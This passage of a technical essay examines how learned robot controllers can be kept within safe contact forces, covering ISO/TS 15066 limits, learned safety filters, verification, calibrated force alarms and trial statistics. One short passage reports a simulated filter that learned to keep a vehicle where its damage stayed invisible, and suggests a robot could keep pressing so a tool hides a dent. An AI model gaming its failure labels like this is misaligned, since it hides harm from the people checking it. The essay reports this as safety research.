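The specification treats the body part as a spring. If F is the largest permitted force on the body part and k is its stiffness, it may absorb at most F²/(2k) of energy. The same formula applies to the contact under the pry bar.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains how this energy becomes a speed limit. The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which all the kinetic energy of the relative motion goes into the body part:

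E = ½ μ v², where μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

Here v is the relative speed, m_h the mass of the body part and m_r the effective mass of the robot, for which the specification allows half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. *Safe physical HRI* gives 40 kg for the chest and 23.9 kg for the moving parts of the researchers' arm, so m_r is 11.95 kg and μ is 9.2 kg. DGUV gives a chest stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 N. The arm may therefore transfer

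E = 280² / 50,000 = 1.57 J

which it reaches at v = √(2 × 1.57 / 9.2) = 0.58 m/s.

That speed assumes a broad contact surface. If the surface is only 1 cm², the pressure limit of 240 N/cm² for a brief impact reduces the permitted force to 240 N and the speed to 0.50 m/s. The researchers chose a more cautious 0.42 m/s.

If the same arm carries a 1 kg pry bar with its 0.2 cm² edge pointing forwards, the pressure limit allows only 48 N. The maximum safe speed then falls to 0.10 m/s, a sixth of its previous value, and the energy to 0.05 J, even though the arm and its policy have not changed.

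The formula also depends on rough assumptions about the robot and the person. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) notes that a robot's effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. If the person has their back to a wall and can't recoil, the collision involves the arm's full 11.95 kg instead of 9.2 kg, and the broad surface reaches 280 N at 0.51 m/s. The limits for a trapped body part then also apply, so the arm must not keep pushing with more than 140 N.

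Engineers can build the calculation into the program below the policy. The energy-tank paper uses it to design an energy budget, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses it in a controller that varies its impedance. Assuming that contact is always possible makes the robot move slowly even when everybody is far away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Some systems therefore apply these speed limits only when a person is near.

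None of these limits covers the splinter in the pry bar example. The strained load stores 1.8 J, more than the arm is allowed to transfer to a person's chest, but the calculation includes only the moving robot and what it carries.

### Sharp, hot and powered tools

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a weak or force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. According to DGUV's guide, the arm's strength alone can't answer this, because the assessment covers the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece.

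A blade that touches a hand along 10 mm of an edge 0.1 mm wide has a contact area of 0.01 cm². At the pressure limit of 190 N/cm², the robot could press with 1.9 N, which is too little for most cutting. Even 1.9 N may be too high a limit for a blade. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, describe the force limits as values for blunt contact and the pressure limits as values for "semi-sharp" contact. The experiment behind the pressure limits measured when pressure starts to hurt, which doesn't show when a blade starts to cut.

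If measured pressures are still too high after the engineer has reduced force and speed, DGUV advises changing the design to use larger surfaces, padding or rounded edges. A knife can't cut with a rounded edge, so a sharp tool normally needs a guard or a robot that stops before anyone can reach it.

Force limits don't protect against burns. A soldering iron can burn someone while pressing with almost no force, so the engineer has to assess that hazard separately. ISO 10218-2:2025 doesn't cover some dangerous materials, such as molten metal and acids (ISO, 2025).

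A powered tool has its own energy source. The robot's energy tank includes the energy the arm's motors put into a drill's handle, but not the energy the drill's motor puts into the bit. The arm and drill together also aren't passive, so Colgate and Hogan's guarantee no longer holds.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

Stopping the motors is the usual response when a robot exceeds a limit, but it can be dangerous in the middle of a task. If the arm goes limp while it is prying, the strained load pushes the bar back, and the 1.8 J stored in the load could throw a 2 kg hand backwards at 1.3 m/s. If brakes lock the arm instead, the bar keeps pressing with 600 N on the load and on any finger caught under the tip. DGUV therefore requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

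Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that stopping a physical action halfway can create its own risks. He recommends choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act and comparing what it does with an approved stopping plan.

A robot that has to balance can't safely go limp, even when idle. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, in which a safety engineer says that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you." A two-legged model from the German company Neura Robotics weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, gravity does about 550 J of work, 350 times the energy allowed for the chest in the worked collision. An energy tank wouldn't count any of this work, because the motors don't do it.

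Neura's founder says the company's robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a demolition. Dexmate avoids the balance problem by putting the battery and electronics in a heavy base on wheels. For a legged robot, though, the safest response to a fault may require the balance controller to keep working. If that controller is learned, the engineer can no longer treat it as untrusted, because the emergency response depends on it.

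ISO's existing standards don't cover this hazard in industrial robots. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. ISO has begun consultation on a committee draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said in early 2026 that publication was planned for about May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported.

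The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO 10218-2:2025 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, so neither covers a humanoid in a home kitchen.

### Reports of excessive force

There is little public evidence about humanoids injuring people. Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The same story mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant.

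The most specific claims about force come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel claims that Figure AI wrongfully dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He also alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

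The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep according to Futurism's quotation from the complaint, or three quarters of an inch (19 mm) according to Robotics and Automation News. Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*.

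These are allegations, and the reports don't identify what caused the malfunction. If the account is accurate, it would show that no limit outside the controller kept the blow to a safe level, but not that the controller lacked a model of force. For comparison, ISO/TS 15066 limits force on the skull to 130 N, even in a brief impact.

### When the limit itself is learned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is due to govern machines sold in the EU from January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, says the law requires a third party to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if they ensure safety functions. The same requirement covers learned systems of this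 kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine.

The classification depends on what the network is used for, not on what it represents. If a learned policy only controls how the robot pries, and a conventional force limit protects people, the policy does not ensure a safety function. But if the manufacturer replaces the force sensor with a network that estimates force from images, and uses the estimate to trigger a stop, that network does ensure a safety function. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason not to use learned components to limit force.

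It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because training has already made the network's behaviour complex and hard to predict. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, and its interpretation isn't binding.

### A tool nobody assessed

When force is limited outside the controller, the engineer has to understand force instead. Suppose a finger could get trapped under the tip of the pry bar. At a lever ratio of 20, the 140 N limit allows a push of 7 N at the handle. The pressure limit is stricter, since 190 N/cm² on a 0.2 cm² edge allows only 38 N at the tip, or 1.9 N at the handle. The job needs 600 N at the tip, so any setting that protects the finger is too weak for the job, and the engineer has to keep hands away from the tip. Working this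 out requires knowing the lever ratio, the shape of the tip and the force the task needs.

This arrangement suits a robot that does one job with one tool. DGUV asks for new measurements when the program, the parts or the application changes, which may happen a few times a year in a factory. A general-purpose robot could change tools every few minutes. If it can't find the pry bar and picks up a garden spade, its force limit stays the same, although the force at the tip and the area it acts on are different. Moving the fulcrum can invalidate the assessment even with the same bar. When the fulcrum is 7.5 mm closer to the tip, as in the earlier test for tool users, the 7 N limit allows 287 N on the finger.

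European law is unclear about who is responsible for assessing the spade. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that affects safety enough to require new protective measures. It is uncertain whether a robot's own choice of tool counts as such a change.

An engineer could let the robot use only tools from an approved list. The robot would then have to recognise them reliably, and if a learned vision model did this, it would probably become part of a safety function and need a third-party assessment. The engineer could instead set a single force limit based on the worst tool imaginable. If any tool might multiply force by 41 and end in a 0.2 cm² edge, the robot could push with only 0.9 N, too little for most work. Stopping the robot whenever someone comes near would protect that person from the tool,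 but the fulcrum could still damage the worktop, and the robot could no longer work beside people.

The robot could also assess the spade by weighing it, finding where it touches the ground, and pushing lightly before pushing hard. From those measurements, it could work out how much force it can apply at the handle while keeping the force at the tip safe. The robot would then have an internal model of force again, and the engineer would need a way to check the model's accuracy before relying on it.

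## Checking safety through the controller's internal model

According to the mechanism view, a robot's internal model of force also gives engineers a way to check safety. If the controller represents force explicitly, an engineer can compare the model with measurements and then calculate which situations are safe, including ones nobody has tried.

### Calculating which states are safe

Reachability analysis starts from a set of failures, such as every state in which a contact force exceeds 40 N. It then works backwards to find the states from which no action can prevent a failure. Let l(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is negative during a failure, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a. The value V of a state is

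V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V is therefore the worst margin that will occur if the robot takes the best possible actions from now on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid the failure.

Suppose a 2 kg hand is approaching a surface that it must not press with more than 40 N, and its motors can brake with B = 30 N. A surface of stiffness k gives by x = 40/k before the force reaches the limit. At a distance d and speed v, the hand can still stop in time if

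½ m v² ≤ ½ k x² + B (d + x)

The left side is the hand's kinetic energy, and the right side is the energy that the surface and the brakes can absorb before the force passes 40 N.

| Contact stiffness | Fastest safe speed on contact | Fastest safe speed 10 mm away |
|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m (foam) | 2.0 m/s | 2.07 m/s |
| 20,000 N/m | 0.32 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 200,000 N/m | 0.10 m/s | 0.56 m/s |

If the hand is 10 mm from the 20,000 N/m surface and moving toward it at 0.7 m/s, the contact force is still zero, so l is 40 N. But the force will peak at 62 N even with full braking, so V is −22 N. The same position and speed would be safe in front of foam.

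This calculation covers every combination of distance and speed, and it depends on four numbers (mass, braking force, stiffness and the limit) that an engineer can measure or choose. But more computation can't make up for a wrong stiffness value, and a camera may not show the correct one.

A control barrier function is a related tool. It is a function h that is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states. In discrete time, the usual condition is that every state in the set has at least one action for which

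h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1

If the robot chooses only such actions, h never becomes negative. With α at 0.1, one action can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the robot slows down gradually instead of braking at the last moment.

The right side of the energy condition minus the left side is a valid barrier function during the approach, because full braking leaves this difference unchanged, so a suitable action always exists. At 10 mm and 0.5 m/s the difference is 0.15 J, and the next action must leave at least 0.135 J. The remaining force margin, 40 N minus the present force, is not a valid barrier function here, because it is still 40 N when the hand is 10 mm away at 0.7 m/s and a failure is unavoidable.

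### Filters built on learned world models

Engineers can rarely write down f for a robot handling a bag or a strained lid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces f with a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies l. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces an approximation of V and a backup policy trained to keep V high.

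The result is a safety filter. Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The filter can supervise any task policy or a person operating the robot by remote control.

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car, where they could compute the correct answer. The image-based backup policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting points where one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy that received the car's true state. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

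The task for a real arm was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 of deliberate spills. The researchers then trained a task policy on demonstrations with the bag secretly sealed, so the policy learned to lift it by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 73.4% of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 26.4%, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

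The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and felt more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model's predictions did not carry over to their different mechanics. A filter that still works when an object's appearance changes can therefore fail when its mechanics change, as many animals did with the trap tube.

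Later work from the same group has made these filters smoother and more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function, so that the filter corrects an action instead of replacing it. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is working. This works for a spill, but an image can't specify a force limit such as 40 N.

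Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantees, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each contain errors. A 2026 survey, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, likewise describes such filters as useful empirical safeguards that lack strict guarantees.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification can provide a guarantee, though of a narrower kind. A test checks one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, while verification proves that a property holds for every input in a set X:

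for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

Here f is the network and ψ is a property of its output. The software searches for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, ψ holds.

For example, a network with one hidden unit might calculate max(0, 2a − b) from two inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, then set the robot's target 5 + 10 × that value millimetres ahead of the hand. The unit's value lies between 0 and 2, so the target is always between 5 and 25 mm ahead. Simple bounds like this become too wide in larger networks because they ignore how the units vary together. Many verifiers therefore split the set of inputs into pieces and bound the output on each.

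A bound on the target does not by itself limit contact force. With a low-level stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 25 mm ahead produces a steady push of 25 N at the hand. The pry bar increases that to 500 N at its tip, or 1,025 N if the fulcrum moves 7.5 mm closer to the tip. The network and the proof are the same in both cases. Extending the proof to force requires the stiffness, the lever ratio and a model of the contact.

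A proof about the network alone also doesn't cover what happens as the robot's movements change its next inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the larger problem, which combines the network with a set of starting states, possible disturbances, unsafe states and equations for how the system moves. Those equations are assumptions, and if they describe the contact incorrectly, a correct proof still won't apply to the real robot.

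According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on automated drug delivery, tools that calculate the future states of such a system can do so only for a limited time ahead, because their approximation errors accumulate. The paper describes an alternative in which an engineer first proves that every controller obeying certain rules keeps the system safe indefinitely, and then verifies that the network obeys them. Researchers have done this for aircraft collision avoidance. For a pry bar, the rules would have to come from the mechanics of the lever.

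The networks that researchers verify are small by the standards of current robotics. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) reports that verified controllers generally have several fully connected layers, and that few studies deal directly with camera images. One example in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) is a simulated drone that flies in two dimensions and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. The proof for this drone assumes linear dynamics and divides the environment into discrete regions, which the survey describes as unrealistic in most cases. By contrast, the world models that Tristram and colleagues probed for force have up to 14 billion parameters.

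Verification tools are improving, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares their speed and the size of the problems they can handle. Even a faster tool would still need a description of the inputs. A set of joint angles is easy to define, as is a set of pictures whose pixels differ slightly from one photograph, but nobody knows how to define the set of all images in which a robot holds a pry bar.

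### A force estimate as an alarm

A more modest approach is to estimate the contact force and stop the robot when the estimate gets too high. Suppose the limit is 40 N, and an engineer compares the estimates with a force sensor on contacts not used in training. If the true force exceeds the estimate by less than 12 N in 95% of these contacts, the robot must stop at an estimated 28 N, because 28 + 12 = 40.

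Because of the margin, the robot stops at 28 N even when the estimate is accurate and it could safely have used 39 N. The robot also takes time to react. If the force is growing by 50 N a second, as in the earlier example of a blocked tool, and the robot checks 15 times a second, the force can rise by 3.3 N between checks, so the threshold should be below 25 N.

The 95% figure applies to new contacts only if they come from the same mixture of conditions as the held-out ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If all the held-out contacts involved a steel bar and a wooden crate, the figure doesn't apply to a spade or a plastic lid. The estimate must also be of the force at the tool's tip, because with a lever ratio of 20, an error of 12 N at the hand corresponds to 240 N at the tip.

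Even with familiar tools, the alarm could meet the engineer's target while missing every dangerous contact. Suppose only 30 of 1,000 held-out contacts exceeded 40 N. The engineer's 5% allowance permits 50 large underestimates, which could include all 30 of those contacts. This could easily happen with an estimator that rarely outputs high values, like the force probes described earlier.

The engineer can fix this by setting the threshold using only dangerous contacts. The engineer records, say, 99 contacts above 40 N on a dummy, ranks the controller's force estimates for them, and sets the alarm threshold at the fifth lowest estimate, such as 21 N. Under the same conditions, the estimate for a new dangerous contact then has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. This method, called conformal calibration, works for any estimator, but a poor one causes more false alarms.

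*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this trade-off on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a filter had to prevent spills. One world model used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor in the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

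Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters on 50 spills, aiming for each to miss 12% of spills. After calibration, each filter allowed a spill in 14% of 50 runs with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch let the robot finish in 60% of runs, compared with 18% for the camera-only filter. Lacking touch therefore no longer caused extra spills, but it kept the robot from finishing many harmless pours.

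A low overall miss rate can still hide a high rate for one kind of danger. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball that had to avoid the walls of a maze and a block whose position varied. They calibrated a filter to miss 2% of dangerous actions. It missed 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those in which the block was the danger. An alarm for a pry bar could likewise meet its target by reliably detecting dangerous contact with lids and worktops, yet miss many contacts with fingers. The engineer would have to calibrate it separately on fingers.

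### When the model is wrong at contact

A tool 1 mm from a surface exerts no force on it, but a tool pressed 1 mm into a contact with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m exerts 20 N. Nakamura and colleagues note that the usual continuous-time theory of reachability assumes that a small change in state changes the motion by at most a proportional amount. A perfectly rigid contact breaks this assumption. Their own version of the theory requires only bounded dynamics, but a network that learns from examples is still likely to smooth out a sudden change.

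One remedy is a larger safety margin. Mootz and colleagues cite a proof that a barrier function on a latent state keeps the real system safe if it keeps a distance from the unsafe states proportional to the world model's largest error. At a stiff contact, the required margin can take up the entire force limit. If the model misplaces a surface with a stiffness of 200,000 N/m by 1 mm, the force error is 200 N, so no margin within a 40 N limit is large enough.

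A soft low-level controller reduces this error, as in the earlier example of an arm that ended up too low. The learned model can therefore be less accurate for slow work, but a soft controller doesn't help with a fast impact.

Engineers can also measure the model's errors while the robot is working. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this after showing how earlier filters miss such errors. In a simulation, a car's speed rose by half in a slippery zone that was absent from its world model's training data, and two existing filters let the car crash. One filter becomes cautious when several learned predictors disagree, but the predictors agreed and were all wrong. The other compares the value function with its training target, but these also agreed because both came from the same faulty world model.

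Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. If recent predictions have been poor, it checks a wider range of states around the new prediction and acts on the lowest value of V in that range. They tested it in 480 runs on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Their filter still prevented many failures when the throw included a sudden jerk, while Nakamura and colleagues' filter prevented few. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's.

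This method can respond only after it observes an error. Each check takes about 40 milliseconds, and the robot acts 15 times a second. In the earlier example, a hand that touches the 20,000 N/m surface at the fastest safe speed reaches 40 N in about 11 milliseconds. The method could therefore help while a robot slowly loads a pry bar, but it would be too late for a hard knock or a load that suddenly gives way. Cao and Bansal also state that it offers no formal safety guarantee.

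### When the sensors do not reveal the hidden variable

Mootz and colleagues prove that filters also face the problem of the steel and plastic lids that look the same. If two situations produce the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision about an action in both, however good its classifier is.

The information needed to tell the situations apart may be missing from the sensor data, or the world model's encoder may have discarded it. The encoder had discarded it in the maze, where the block was visible in the images but moving it barely changed the latent state. When Mootz and colleagues tested pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one. Adding safety labels to the world model's training let the filter distinguish them in 10% of pairs. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reached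 86%, and its filter blocked 16% of safe actions instead of 30%.

A second encoder can't recover information the sensors didn't record. Kim and colleagues studied this problem with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only an ordinary camera, it did so in 15% of trials.

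In another simulation, a vehicle overheated on a hot patch but looked burnt only after leaving it. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the patch, where the damage stayed invisible. Similarly, if people label failures by looking for dents, and the tool covers the dent while it presses, a filter could learn to keep the tool pressing.

Kim and colleagues improved the camera-only filter for the wax by training its world model to predict infrared images as well. The finished robot still used only the ordinary camera, but it now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The temperature at which it lifted the pan varied more, and it often lifted well before it needed to, because the ordinary images contained no more information about the current temperature than before. The training apparently taught the model that lifting reduces the danger, but not how to tell how close the danger was.

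For force, this suggests that a camera-only robot might learn that easing off is safer than pushing, but not learn when it has to ease off. The video models that Tristram and colleagues probed encoded little about the size of contact forces, so a robot that needs to stop at a particular force needs a force sensor, or a test push that lets it measure the stiffness it can't see.

### When nothing acts on the estimate

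Checking a controller's model of force is of little use if the controller's actions don't depend on that model. In the simulations by Tan and colleagues, one network encoded drag almost perfectly but predicted its effect in the wrong direction, so an engineer who checked only the encoded value would have approved the network.

A filter partly solves this, because it acts on its own estimate whatever the task policy does. An engineer can test the connection by feeding the alarm a false reading of 35 N while the robot touches nothing. If the robot keeps moving, the estimate isn't reaching the brakes. This test is much easier than overwriting a value spread across a large policy's internal state.

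However, the backup action also has to work. In the wax experiment, the camera-only filter often took over from the task policy, but its backup policy left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem with a simple backup, braking. The ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards in all 2,500 cases they checked.

Prying has no backup that simple. Neither a limp arm nor a locked one is safe while the load is strained, so the robot has to reduce the force in a controlled way. If its hand retreats at 50 mm a second from the 120 mm position in the pry bar example, the force at the tip takes 1.8 seconds to fall from 600 N to 140 N. That is too slow if a finger is under the tip, but it may be too fast if the fulcrum is about to slip. The engineer therefore has to check the backup against a model of force as well, or test it on the real bar.

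## Checking safety by testing behaviour

Under the outcome view, engineers should test the whole controller on the real bar, not only its backup action. They can vary the conditions, watch what the robot does, and claim safety only for the range of conditions tested. For example, they might claim that one version of a controller, using one steel bar, kept the force at the tip below 700 N on loads with a stiffness of up to 100,000 N/m, with the fulcrum 10 to 20 mm from the tip. They can make this claim without knowing what the network encodes, but it doesn't cover a garden spade or the same controller after further training.

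### Objects that look alike

The engineer first lists the hidden variables that matter for the tool, then builds objects that look the same but differ in one of them. A set for the pry bar could look like this:

| Hidden variable | A change the camera does not show |
|---|---|
| Contact stiffness | A softer or stiffer spring under the same lid |
| Sticking | A magnet under the lid that lets go at a chosen force |
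| Mass | A metal insert inside the load |
| Friction | Clear tape on the fulcrum |
| Tool length | A longer bar whose far end is outside the camera's view |

In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) 3D-printed objects of this kind. Hidden springs set the force needed to press a door handle or push a plug into an outlet, so it depends little on how exactly the parts fit. Copies from two printers differed by at most 1.2 N. The printed handles needed 5.0 to 9.5 N, almost the same range as three real handles. The printed outlets needed 8 to 29 N, while the two real ones ranged from 5 to 37 N. Passing every test with the printed outlets therefore would not show that a robot can handle the tighter real one.

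Changing one variable at a time makes a failure easier to interpret. *PhyDEX* (2026) describes a test with three printed cubes that look identical: a standard one, one with its centre of mass near a corner, and a light one. ForceVLA, the policy with force readings, succeeded in 58% of trials with the standard cube and 40% with the light one. But the researchers also put low-friction tape on the gripper for the light cube, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from weight rather than friction.

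A test of understanding has to give the robot some clue to the hidden change, as explained earlier for animals, but a safety test doesn't have to, because real lids may give no clue. If a controller is safe only when it gets a clue, the engineer can require it to make a light test push before every hard one.

Even a clear clue that an object's mass has changed may not help a controller handle it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports testing six VLAs on objects whose mass had changed but whose shape had not, with instructions that mentioned the new contents. Success fell, and although three of the policies changed how they lifted, none lifted heavier objects more slowly the way people do.

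### Recording force as well as success

Xiang and colleagues tested four policies 30 times each on every task and recorded how often the force at the wrist went above 40 N. Two, Diffusion Policy and π0.5, used only vision. The other two, RDP and FTP-1, add fingertip touch sensors to those designs. Each cell below gives the number of successes out of 30, then the share of attempts above 40 N.

| Task | Diffusion Policy | RDP (with touch) | π0.5 | FTP-1 (with touch) |
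|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a nut | 8, 33% | 0, 27% | 14, 27% | 14, 83% |
| Plugging in a charger | 2, 80% | 4, 83% | 6, 40% | 4, 40% |
| Opening a door | 30, 10% | 29, 63% | 30, 7% | 29, 43% |

π0.5 and FTP-1 threaded the nut equally often, but FTP-1 exceeded 40 N in three times as many attempts. All four policies opened the door almost every time, so their success rates would not have revealed that one of them exceeded 40 N in 7% of attempts and another in 63%. Some of the force came from collisions behind the fingertips, where the touch sensors could not detect them.

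How far the door's knob had to turn to release the latch was also hidden. In training it was 60 degrees. The researchers then substituted doors that looked the same but needed 72 or 80 degrees. Three policies succeeded about half as often at 72 degrees and almost never at 80, while RDP still succeeded in 80% of attempts at 72 degrees and 53% at 80. Measurements of the wrist showed that RDP did better because it turned the knob further when the door required it. The other three turned it about as far as before and succeeded only when their normal variation took them far enough.

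RDP therefore adapted best of the four to a hidden change, so an engineer who tested only for adaptation would have picked it as the safest. But on the ordinary door, it exceeded 40 N more often than the other three.

To test prying, the engineer needs to measure force under the lid instead of at the wrist, with a sensor fast enough to catch a short knock. The engineer should set the permitted force before testing starts, and must count failed attempts as well. This is easier in simulation, where *ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each of seven tasks one hidden variable and counts damage separately from success.

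### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Completing 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that a robot fails at most 1% of the time, because a robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or nearly seven months at one a minute without a break. The certified safety functions described earlier must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for a single robot.

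A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineer then retrains the controller, the count has to restart from zero because the earlier trials tested a different network. Repeated restarts also weaken the evidence. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If an engineer retrains it ten times without lowering that rate, the chance that at least one version completes 300 trials without a failure is about 40%.

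Random trials are especially poor at finding rare conditions. Suppose one lid in 500 is stuck, and the robot uses dangerous force on every stuck lid. The chance that 300 randomly chosen lids include no stuck one is

(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The robot would pass more often than not. The engineer would need about 1,500 random lids for a 95% chance of including one that sticks. Making 30 stuck lids on purpose takes much less work. If the robot handles all 30 safely, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on stuck lids is at most 9.5%, so stuck lids cause at most 0.019% of all attempts to fail. Getting a bound that low from random lids would take about 16,000 trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that one lid in 500 sticks, which has to be established by a survey of real lids, and it doesn't cover dangers other than sticking.

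The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tested matters, not the number of attempts, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). If an engineer tests ten lids 30 times each, the 300 trials cover only ten lids. Even with no failures, the robot could still be unable to handle up to 26% of lids in general.

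### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) is one of the most careful evaluations of learned manipulation. It compares policies trained on a single task with large behaviour models, which learn from demonstrations of many tasks, in this case about 1,700 hours of them. The comparison used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

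The researchers ran each policy 50 times per real task and condition, and usually 200 times in simulation. The people running the real trials didn't know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. An image overlay helped them place the objects in the same positions for each policy. Other people then checked about 27% of the scores and disagreed with 2.3% of the verdicts on success. For each success rate, the researchers plotted a Bayesian posterior, a curve showing how plausible each possible true rate is given the results.

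Even 200 test runs often weren't enough to show which policy was better. Under normal conditions, the large model given extra training on the task was clearly better on only 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Their own uncertainty intervals apply to individual trained networks and leave out variation between training runs.

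The study has two gaps as a test of safety. It measured success and how many steps of a task the robot completed, but not force. It also varied its simulated scenes mostly in lighting, colours and camera position. The real tests included unfamiliar objects, which probably differed in weight and friction, but the researchers chose them for being new and did not control either property.

It is hard to guess which test conditions will reveal a fault. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, the large model never moved from its starting position. This fault disappeared when the researchers changed the scene's appearance. A tester who assumed that familiar conditions are the easiest, and so tried only the changed ones, would have missed it.

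Most research groups run far fewer trials. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *HABIT* (2026) describes 20 trials as standard practice and calls formal estimates of variance impractical because real trials are so costly. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 per task, which its developers say leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. They recommend at least 100 trials for conclusions about single tasks. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of only 72%, according to the 95% intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

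The table applies the formula for clean trials to these sample sizes.

| Trials per condition | Used by | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | *RoboLab* | 26% |
| 20 | *HABIT* | 14% |
| 30 | Xiang and colleagues | 9.5% |
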